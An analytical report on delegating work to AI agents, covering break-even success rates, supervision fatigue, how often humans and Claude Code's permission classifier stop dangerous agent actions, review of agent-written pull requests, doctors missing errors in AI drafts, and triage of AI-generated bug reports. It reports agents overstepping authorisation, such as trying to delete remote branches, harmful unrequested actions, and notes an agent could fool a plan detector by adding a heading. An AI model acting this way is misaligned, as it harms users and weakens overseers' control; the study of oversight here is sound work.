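Most people are well below these limits. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that just over 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, counted 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every workday of human labour among OpenAI's researchers in mid-August. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents at once.

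If a researcher spent a full eight-hour day supervising 5.7 agent workdays, each hour of agent work would get about 10.5 minutes of attention. The real figure is probably lower, because researchers have other things to do. But a person doesn't necessarily supervise every agent directly. When OpenAI's September report counts agents running at once, it includes subagents, which other agents start. Long runtimes also don't prove that the work is useful, and some of the researchers interviewed complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement.

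### The success rate at which delegation pays

Running many agents saves time only if enough of their work is usable. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a benchmark that OpenAI built from professional tasks in 44 occupations, give a way to calculate this. In their model, a professional asks an AI model to do a task, reviews the result and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

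time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's run time, R is the review time, H is how long the professional would take without the model, and w is the model's success rate. Delegation saves time if the total is less than H, which means that

w > (M + R) / H

The professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt at it. If the model's run time is negligible, delegation saves time when the success rate exceeds 109/404, or 27%.

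| Model | Success rate | Speed of model alone | One try, then do it yourself | Retry until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 completed tasks 90 times as fast as a professional, but trying it once made the professional only 12% faster. Using GPT-4o made the professional slower, because after most reviews the professional had to do the task anyway. Today's models are much better, but even a model that never failed would make the professional only 3.7 times as fast if each review still took 109 minutes.

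The last column assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, because the professional would improve the instructions and get quicker at reviewing. But a model that fails a task once may lack something the task requires, and further attempts would then waste more review time.

The time saved depends heavily on how success is defined. The success rate in the table counts only outputs that graders preferred to a professional's work. When other experts rated the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and most of the rest were for usable work. This implies that more than 80% of all GPT-5 outputs were usable. A professional willing to accept any usable output would then have been more than twice as fast with GPT-5's help.

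The review time is also uncertain. Graders had to read the request and its reference files and compare at least two pieces of work, whereas someone who set the task would already know much of the material. But the formula leaves out the time spent explaining the task to the model. In a separate experiment, GPT-5 performed worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, so people who save time on instructions may lose it again through failures.

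A person who does other work while the agent runs can leave M out of the calculation. This links the threshold to fan-out, because a person who fills the waiting time by running several agents in parallel needs to count only their own attention. However, switching between agents makes each review longer.

### Success rates on research tasks at OpenAI

If a task would take a person three hours and reviewing the agent's work takes one hour, delegation saves time on average only when the agent succeeds more than 33% of the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents succeed on tasks from the company's researchers. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate without human intervention was 46% in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates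 Vary by Task* (2026).

The rates also vary by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI's figures for these two types aren't tied to a task length, so applying them to a three-hour task is only an illustration:

| Work | Success rate | Expected time with a one-hour review | Time saved | Longest review that still pays |
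|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 23% | 3 h 19 min | −19 min | 41 min |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 46% | 2 h 37 min | 23 min | 83 min |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 1 h 38 min | 82 min | 142 min |
| Code that serves models | 25% | 3 h 15 min | −15 min | 45 min |

At the October rate, delegation reduces the time spent by an average of 13%. A researcher who delegates the monitoring but writes the serving code does much better than one who delegates both.

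Agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, up from 13% in March. At the October rate, delegating a six-hour task saves 66 minutes on average if the review takes one hour, but only 6 minutes if it takes two.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the figures may overstate how much agents' abilities have improved. The rates also cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. They would probably be lower for the tasks researchers kept for themselves, so someone who delegated everything shouldn't expect 46%.

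In other ways, the calculation understates the time agents save. The 46% excludes tasks that succeeded after a researcher stepped in, even though a short correction may have saved hours. According to OpenAI's September report, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one intervention. A failed attempt can also produce something useful, such as a working test. If a failed attempt shortens the person's own work by a fifth, the success rate needed to break even on the three-hour task falls from 33% to 17%.

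OpenAI's researchers seem to value agents far more than a 13% saving would justify. The company asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. They may overestimate the benefit, as people often do with tools they like. But they may review most outputs in much less than an hour, or use agents for experiments nobody would otherwise have had time to run.

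The calculation also leaves out the price of agent time. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices. A company that pays such prices needs a higher success rate to save money than to save time.

### When review misses faults

The threshold formula assumes the reviewer rejects every failed output and accepts every good one. If the reviewer misses a failure, nobody redoes the task, so delegation appears to save more time than it does.

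Suppose agents succeed 46% of the time on a three-hour task, and a one-hour review catches 70% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs. The recorded time averages 2 hours 16 minutes per task, compared with 2 hours 37 minutes with a perfect reviewer, but 28% of the accepted outputs are faulty. If finding and repairing each missed error, and any damage it causes, takes more than about 4.5 hours, delegation takes longer overall than doing the task by hand.

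Average repair time is also a poor guide when a few errors are extremely harmful. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of the ratings for GPT-5's losing outputs were "catastrophic", a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. One such output could cancel the savings from hundreds of successful tasks.

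The formula also assumes that the professional's own work is always acceptable, which makes delegation look worse. A fair comparison would count the errors that remain in both the professional's work and the agent's reviewed work. If the professional's work contains as many serious errors as the agent's reviewed work, those errors are no reason to avoid delegating.

### Time spent on AI-drafted patient messages

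Delegating short pieces of writing can save little time, because reading a draft takes much of the time needed to write one. At the Dutch hospital, clinicians who used a GPT-4 draft started their reply 19 seconds later and spent 14 fewer seconds writing it.

A draft that saves 14 seconds of writing but adds 19 seconds of reading can't save time, even if it is usable every time. If a draft had replaced all 88 seconds of writing, it would have needed to be usable only 22% of the time (19/88) to make up for the extra reading. Overall, the drafts probably made little difference to the clinicians' workload.

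Even that may make the drafts look more useful than they are, because clinicians chose when to use them. They probably kept the text more often for simple questions, which they could have answered quickly anyway. A trial that randomly assigned drafts to messages would avoid this problem.

Drafts may save more time on long replies, since people usually read faster than they write. But a longer draft also takes longer to review if the clinician has to check each statement against the patient's record. A clinician who skips those checks saves time but may send the patient a mistake.

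### The strain of supervising agents

The formulas assume that a supervisor's attention stays constant through the day, but supervising AI seems to be unusually tiring. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. Overseeing agents was the most tiring way to use AI, according to ITPro. Workers who did a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those who did little.

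These differences don't prove that oversight causes the fatigue. People who oversee a lot of AI work may already have had more demanding jobs, and all the measures are self-reported. Only 14% of those who used AI said they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their "cognitive capacity", according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

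Workers in the survey reported higher productivity when they used up to three AI tools, but much lower productivity with four or more, according to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026). This suggests that juggling different systems is hard, but it doesn't show that people can supervise only three agents, because the survey counted tools, not agents running at once. Someone running six copies of one coding agent uses only one tool, while someone with four tools may never run two at the same time.

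Bedard and colleagues think that oversight combined with a growing workload is tiring because people must keep track of more outcomes in the same time. This fits the fan-out model. A developer with one agent can rest or do routine work while it runs, but a developer with six spends all that time making decisions about the other five. Bedard told Rogelberg that people felt there were "too many decisions to make".

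Fatigue probably also lowers the number of agents a person can supervise well. If an interaction that took 6 minutes in the morning takes a tired reviewer 10 minutes, the limit falls from six agents to four. A reviewer who keeps all six running has to check each one less carefully, and some of the workers with brain fry said they were making more small mistakes.

Workers reported less brain fry when their managers provided training and support. Rogelberg also describes advice from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied a 200-person technology company for eight months. They recommend limiting AI work to a set part of the day and taking a break before difficult decisions. Finished work would then wait longer for review, but for most code changes a few hours' delay does less harm than a bad decision by a tired reviewer.

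## How often reviewers catch an agent's mistakes

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful reviewers could approve this many, because most requests are probably safe. If one action in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The approval rate is therefore a poor measure of how many dangerous actions people stop. The surest way to measure that is to plant dangerous requests and count how many reviewers reject.

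### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

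Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic compared them with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a model that decides whether each action can go ahead without the user's approval. The classifier blocked the command in 937 of the 1,053 cases (89%).

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
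| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. Having a tester check every command as well would have raised the number stopped only slightly, from the classifier's 937 to 943.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. A likely reason is that people stop reading after dozens of harmless prompts. Part of the drop may also reflect which testers got that far, since those who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, unless the vendor randomized where the dangerous commands appeared.

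### Whether developers would do better on their own projects

The testers had little to lose. Developers whose own files are at risk may read more carefully, and they are more likely to know which commands the task needs. On the other hand, people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes are subtle. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. The 13.6% figure for these testers has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way, but it is only a rough guide to how developers behave at work.

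Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This isn't a catch rate either, since a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. But users refuse only 3% of permission prompts, and the difference suggests that people think harder about a few substantial decisions than about hundreds of small ones.

Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. A person has almost no chance of stopping an action beforehand if it runs without a prompt, so real users without the classifier would catch a smaller share of mistakes than the testers did.

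### The classifier's own mistakes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, gives a worse figure for the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in employees' real sessions. In these cases the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the employee had authorised. In one incident from the company's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

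With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also don't show how people would compare, since some were included only because an employee noticed the danger and refused.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is fast and errs towards blocking. It missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of the safe ones in a sample of 10,000 real actions. The second stage is slower and rechecks every action the first one flagged. This lowers the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted to reduce interruptions.

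In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. An attentive user has an advantage in judging consent because they know what they meant. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

### What this means for 1,000 actions

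Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. On average, the catch rates above lead to these results:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, average over the study | 13.6% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Person, after 50 prompts | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Classifier, on planted commands | 89% | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| Classifier, on real cases | 83% | 8.3 | 1.7 |

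The second row is more realistic for someone who approves all 1,000 actions in one session, because 950 of the prompts come after the fiftieth.

The classifier would also stop about four of the 990 safe actions. Users who refuse 3% of prompts would refuse about 30 actions, nearly all of them safe. Some of those refusals would still be sensible, because a safe action may not be what the user wants.

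Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the planted commands. If its misses are independent, the chance that it stops all ten dangerous actions is 31% at a catch rate of 89% (0.89^10) and 16% at 83%. Anthropic accordingly advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. But careful review seems to be rare, and a team that wants it probably has to reserve it for a handful of actions, so that the reviewer doesn't lose attention while checking the other 990.

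Evidence from real use points in the same direction but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The share in auto mode was 2.4%.

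Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The shares also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of harmful sessions in that mode would look lower even if the classifier stopped nothing.

### How many finished changes a person looks at

Most agent-written pull requests in public projects show no sign of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. No review was recorded for 61.4%, and another 22.7% had only AI reviewers. A person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

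That low figure seems to reflect the projects more than the agents. In repositories for which Duma and colleagues also had human-written pull requests, people took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. In the other repositories, people took part in only about 10% of the agents' pull requests.

These are minimum figures, because a maintainer who reads a change and merges it without comment leaves no record of having read it. But some visible participation isn't review. In the shared repositories, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests told the agent to do something, such as fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. The comments that Duma and colleagues classed as human review include remarks as slight as "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

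Other projects review far more of their code. In the repositories that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show traces.

By June 2026, however, the number of review comments per line had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% for those with no trace of AI use. AI authorship can't fully explain the drop, since the rate fell in both groups, although some of the code in the second group was probably AI-written too. Reviewers may also leave fewer comments per line because changes have become longer.

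Reviewers can't catch mistakes in changes they don't read. If they catch 70% of the faulty changes they read, but read only 30% of all changes, human review stops 21% of the faulty ones. Catching every faulty change they read would raise this only to 30%, while reading all changes with the same care as before would raise it to 70%. Reading all changes would take more than three times as many hours, which few projects have.

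### The evidence that reviewers ask for

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. They asked each practitioner the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. For AI-written code, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving than they did for human-written code, and 11.3% said they required less.

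| Reviewer's usual answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approves after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves when tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks the change if a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves the change and records the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

More respondents said they ran or inspected the tests when checking AI-written logic than when checking human-written logic (65.0% against 52.1%), but they were less willing to treat a pass as sufficient. One wrote that "AI-generated code often looks correct but in fact is not". An agent often writes the tests as well as the code, and some respondents found such tests superficial.

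Respondents also missed having an author to question. Half said they would ask for clarification about difficult logic in an AI-written change, compared with 70.9% for a human-written one. About a fifth said they would rewrite part of the logic themselves to check it, nearly twice the share for human-written code. Both differences put more work on reviewers, whose time is already scarce.

The survey measures intentions, and experiments give less reason for confidence. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as generated by a language model. The researchers rotated the labels so that each passage had one for some participants but not for others.

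Participants spent longer looking at labelled code, up to 60% longer when it was complex. But their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length, which Khojah and colleagues take to mean that they read no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't count how many the participants found, so we can't tell from this study whether the extra time helped.

Rahman and colleagues describe another experiment, by Singh and colleagues, that did measure mistakes. The experiment asked 385 developers whether they would accept revisions to a piece of code. Telling them that an AI had written a revision had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. If that holds for whole pull requests, simplifying a change will help reviewers catch more mistakes than labelling it as written by an agent.

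### Mild reactions to redundant code

Agents often write a new function when the project already has one that does the same job. The new function works, so tests pass, but a developer who later fixes a bug in one copy may overlook the other. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this duplication by converting each function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the code does. It scored each pull request by the greatest similarity between any new function and any existing one. Across 617 pull requests in one busy repository, the average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people.

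Huang and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on review comments from 3,858 pull requests in Python projects. Comments on agents' work contained more neutral and joyful language, and less anger and disgust, than comments on human work. They conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so redundant code builds up unnoticed.

The evidence of redundancy is good, at least in that repository, but the evidence of a blind spot is much weaker. A reviewer can notice duplicated code and politely ask for its removal. In Duma and colleagues' shared repositories, a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to agents, so many comments on agents' work would sound neutral whatever the reviewer thought of the code. The emotion classifier was also trained on general English, in which technical criticism is uncommon. A better test would be to plant duplicate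 functions in changes by agents and people and count how often reviewers object.

### Approval rates that rise with exposure

Individual reviewers become more lenient as they see more agent-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews for 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by agents between January and July 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. The rest were comments or requests for changes. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

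Smaller pull requests don't explain the rise, because the typical one didn't shrink. Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general either, because approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The rise also followed each reviewer's number of past reviews more closely than it followed the date.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely cause is habituation, in which people pay less attention to something after encountering it many times without trouble. Between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last, comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because reviewers had longer queues.

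However, better code would produce much the same pattern. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong approves the change without comment, so fewer comments don't necessarily mean that reviewers read less. The agents were updated during those months, which may have improved their code, but Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. Reviewers may also have improved the code, since the person who reviews an agent's change is often the one who requested it, and people learn with practice which tasks to delegate and how to describe them. That would explain why approvals tracked reviewers' experience rather than the date.

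A follow-up on the same data weakens the case for habituation a little further. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, analysed 10,104 comments and found that they didn't become shorter, vaguer or less likely to suggest an action as reviewers gained experience. Reviewers who were paying less attention might be expected to write emptier comments. But reviewers who have stopped reading usually write nothing, and a study of comments can't detect that.

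All these reviewers worked on public projects. At the companies Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers took longer and commented more after the companies began using agents, so attention doesn't always decline. Duma, Huang and both of Yu's teams took their public data from one collection, AIDev, so its peculiarities could affect all four studies.

### Planted errors in messages to patients

Doctors checking AI-drafted messages miss most of the serious errors, according to a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025). They gave 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to edit the drafts as needed and send them. Four drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a failure to recognise signs of a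 possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 doctors would catch four errors in AI-generated drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

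Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without changing a word. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and still left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't prove that a doctor checked the draft's advice. If a doctor read such a message before sending it, the message would presumably be exempt from California's labelling law, and the patient would not be told that an AI had written it.

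Twenty doctors are too few to give a precise rate, and no real patient was waiting for an answer. The doctors didn't know these patients, whereas a family doctor might remember that the child has diabetes. The study also had no group who wrote replies without a draft. Some doctors might have missed the blood clot anyway, in which case the draft failed to prevent the mistake but didn't cause it.

### Automation bias

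Several of these researchers attribute the misses to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Demonstrating this bias requires showing that the recommendation changed the person's judgement, and neither Biro and colleagues nor Anthropic had the comparison group needed to do that. A doctor who overlooks a clot while reviewing a reassuring draft may have been swayed by the draft, or may have been rushed or tired and might have missed the clot without a draft too.

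Experiments in medical diagnosis come closer to measuring how often reviewers catch an agent's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

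*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below the baseline. The same review notes that people defer to AI more when its answer is harder to verify, and that AI explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. Both findings are discouraging for reviewing long code changes that come with a confident summary from the agent.

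### Declining vigilance and rare errors

Reviewers may also catch fewer mistakes as a session goes on. Psychologists call this decline in detection during long periods of monitoring a vigilance decrement. Of the studies here, only Anthropic's measured detection at different points in a session, and the fall it found, from 17% to 5%, is consistent with a vigilance decrement. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their study became less vigilant because most drafts were fine, but their reported results don't compare early errors with late ones. Yu and colleagues found that approvals rose over months, so the rise has more to do with growing trust or habit than with tiredness in one sitting.

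Rare errors make both problems worse. A reviewer who has seen 99 good outputs has reason to expect the next one to be good too, and gets little reward for reading it closely. The doctors missed two thirds of the errors when 22% of the drafts were faulty, and the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands when each tester encountered only one. That fits the theory, but the studies differ in almost everything else, and neither varied how common the errors were. To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers would have to give similar reviewers the same outputs with different proportions of faults.

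As agents improve, reviewers may relax and let through as many faulty outputs as before. Suppose 20 of every 100 outputs are faulty and a reviewer catches 70% of them, so 6 escape. If a better agent produces only 10 faulty outputs but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 40%, 6 still escape. The better agent would save some rework but wouldn't make the accepted outputs any safer. To keep reviewers alert, some organisations regularly plant errors for them to find.

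Reviewers can do far better when errors are common and they know what the output should contain. *For the record* cites a study of speech-recognition clinical notes in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were so frequent that reviewers couldn't assume a note was fine, and clinicians checking their own notes can compare the text with what they remember saying. Simulations suggest that omissions are still particularly hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page.

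## Sorting out low-quality outputs before full review

Reviewers have more time for good work if they can reject poor work early. A person with an AI tool can produce a long, plausible submission in minutes, and reviewers may need hours to find out that it is worthless. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have documented this problem. In 2025, fewer than one in twenty of their security reports described a real vulnerability, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* by Stenberg, curl's lead developer. In July that year, he had written that each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each, or up to 12 hours in total. Some of those people might have only three hours a week for curl.

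The sender does almost none of this work. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report further results from their survey of practitioners. Of the 128 who gave usable answers about unequal effort, 43% described frustration at doing work that the sender had skipped. One called it "unfair and unsustainable" when a change saves its author ten minutes but takes the reviewer an hour. Triage returns some of that work to the sender and limits how long reviewers spend on the rest.

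### From submission to full reading

Entry requirements come first because the sender or a program can check them without a reviewer. A change to curl's code has to pass 200 automated jobs, and Stenberg says nobody needs to spend time on it until it does. No such tests exist for a claimed vulnerability, and he thinks this is why AI-written pull requests caused curl little trouble while poor security reports overwhelmed it. In the survey, two thirds of practitioners wanted an AI-written pull request to pass its tests before they started reviewing it, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code.

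A reviewer then skims the output for reasons to stop reviewing it. A report may be about the project's website instead of the program, or refer to a function that doesn't exist. Survey respondents most often postponed or skipped AI-written pull requests because of vague, generic descriptions (65%), missing tests (51%) and very large changes that hadn't been split up (51%). Of the 477 reports curl received between April 2019 and late 2024, 65% described no bug, and the team usually dismissed such reports within minutes. A long, well-written false report takes much longer to dismiss, and AI has made such reports easy to write.

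Next, the reviewer groups duplicates, so that one reading can settle several submissions. Duplicates have become common in security work because many people run similar models on the same code. Grouping reports by the affected function is quick, but two reports about one function may describe different faults.

If a submission still looks plausible, the reviewer can ask for evidence, such as a script that triggers the bug or a test that fails without the change and passes with it. The request takes a minute, and a sender who never understood the problem may not reply. The evidence is still useful now that AI tools can easily write such scripts, because a reviewer can run the script instead of following a long argument. Running it can show that the program misbehaves, but not that an attacker could benefit.

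Someone reads the submission in full only after this sorting. At curl, a full review means verifying the claim and judging its severity, which can involve reading protocol specifications and trying several versions of the program. If the report is right, the team also has to write a fix and a public advisory.

### A worked example

Suppose a team receives 100 reports, of which 10 are real, and each takes 2 hours to read in full. Reading them all takes 200 hours. A 10-minute screen of every report takes about 17 hours. If it passes 90% of the real reports and 20% of the false ones, the team reads 9 + 18 = 27 reports in full, which takes another 54 hours. The total is about 71 hours, and the screen wrongly rejects one real report.

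| Screen | Real reports passed | False reports passed | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 200 |
| 10 minutes, as above | 9 | 18 | 71 |
| Polished false reports get through (60% pass) | 9 | 54 | 143 |
| Too strict on real reports (60% pass) | 6 | 18 | 65 |
| Takes 45 minutes instead of 10 | 9 | 18 | 129 |

Without the screen, the team could read about 35 reports in 71 hours and would find three or four real ones on average. With it, the team finds more than twice as many in the same time, even though the screen rejects one real report. A third of the reports the team reads in full are then real, instead of a tenth, which may help reviewers stay alert.

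The overly strict screen loses four real reports, but a team that tracks only its workload might prefer it because it takes the fewest hours. The team won't notice the loss unless someone rereads a sample of the rejected reports. Rereading ten takes 20 hours and has a 44% chance of finding at least one of the four. With the better screen, a sample of ten has a 14% chance of including the one lost report. A single sample proves little, but the difference would become clear after several batches.

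### Predicting how much work a change will need

Triage would take less effort if software could predict which submissions will take up the most time. Two studies tested such predictions on pull requests from the AIDev collection.

Dao, Pham and colleagues (*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, 2026) studied 33,707 agent-written pull requests from 2,807 repositories. They added up the reviews and comments on each one and labelled the top fifth as high-effort. Then they trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict the label from information available at submission. The inputs included the lines added and deleted, the number and types of files, the programming language, the agent, the length of the description and whether it contained a plan.

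They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random costly pull request above a random cheap one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Information used | Tested on later pull requests | Tested on different repositories |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Size of the change only | 0.93 | 0.65 |

Pull request size alone does nearly as well as the full model on repositories in the training data, but much worse on new ones. A language model given the text scored 0.52 on new repositories, barely better than guessing. If reviewers looked at the fifth of pull requests that the full model ranked highest, they would see 69% of those that take a lot of effort to review, compared with 20% if they chose at random.

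Most of a model's warnings can be wrong even when its AUC is high. Among changes of fewer than 51 lines, the AUC was 0.96, but only 3.5% of the fifth that the model ranked highest took a lot of effort to review, because so few small changes do. Among changes of 124 to 324 lines, 50% of the top-ranked fifth did.

Dao and colleagues also report that developers merged 28.3% of pull requests within a minute, and that 68.7% of the rest were accepted. The quick merges were smaller, with a median of 68 changed lines against 104, and touched important configuration files less often. The researchers conclude that agents do well on narrow tasks but often give up when a reviewer asks for changes.

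Both halves of that conclusion are weaker than they look. Developers merged 42.9% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex within a minute, but under 3% of those from Claude, Devin or Copilot, and Codex accounts for about 98% of the quick merges. Hardly anyone can review a change properly in under a minute, so those developers had probably checked the work before the pull request existed, or never checked it. As for giving up, Dao and colleagues examined 2,364 pull requests with human feedback and found that only 3.8% were rejected with no new work in the two weeks after the feedback. In some of those cases, the person running the agent may have lost interest.

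Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, had less success. They used similar information about both human and agent pull requests, plus each project's popularity and the time of submission. Their best model for predicting acceptance scored 0.958 on F1, which combines the share of merged pull requests a model identifies with how often its merge predictions are right. But always guessing "merged" scored 0.957, because 92% of the pull requests were merged. Out of every 1,000 pull requests, 82 were rejected, and the published figures imply that the best model identified only three or four of those.

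Effort was also hard to predict. The model explained 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge, with an average error of 24 hours. Pansuriya and colleagues think this is because delays depend heavily on how busy the reviewers are and how the project works. They also tried to predict exact amounts, which is harder than identifying the fifth of pull requests that take the most effort.

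A team could reasonably use such a model to schedule reviews or ask for a large change in smaller pieces. Using it to reject work is much riskier. A change may attract many comments because it is important, and predicting which changes will fail in production is a separate problem. Dao and colleagues suggest quickly rejecting complex changes that have no plan. Their software detects a plan by looking for words such as "plan:" or "steps:", so an agent could pass by adding a heading.

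### How curl's problem changed

From 2019, curl paid a bounty for each confirmed vulnerability. The share of reports that were real fell sharply in 2025 and then recovered:

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| One AI scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% |

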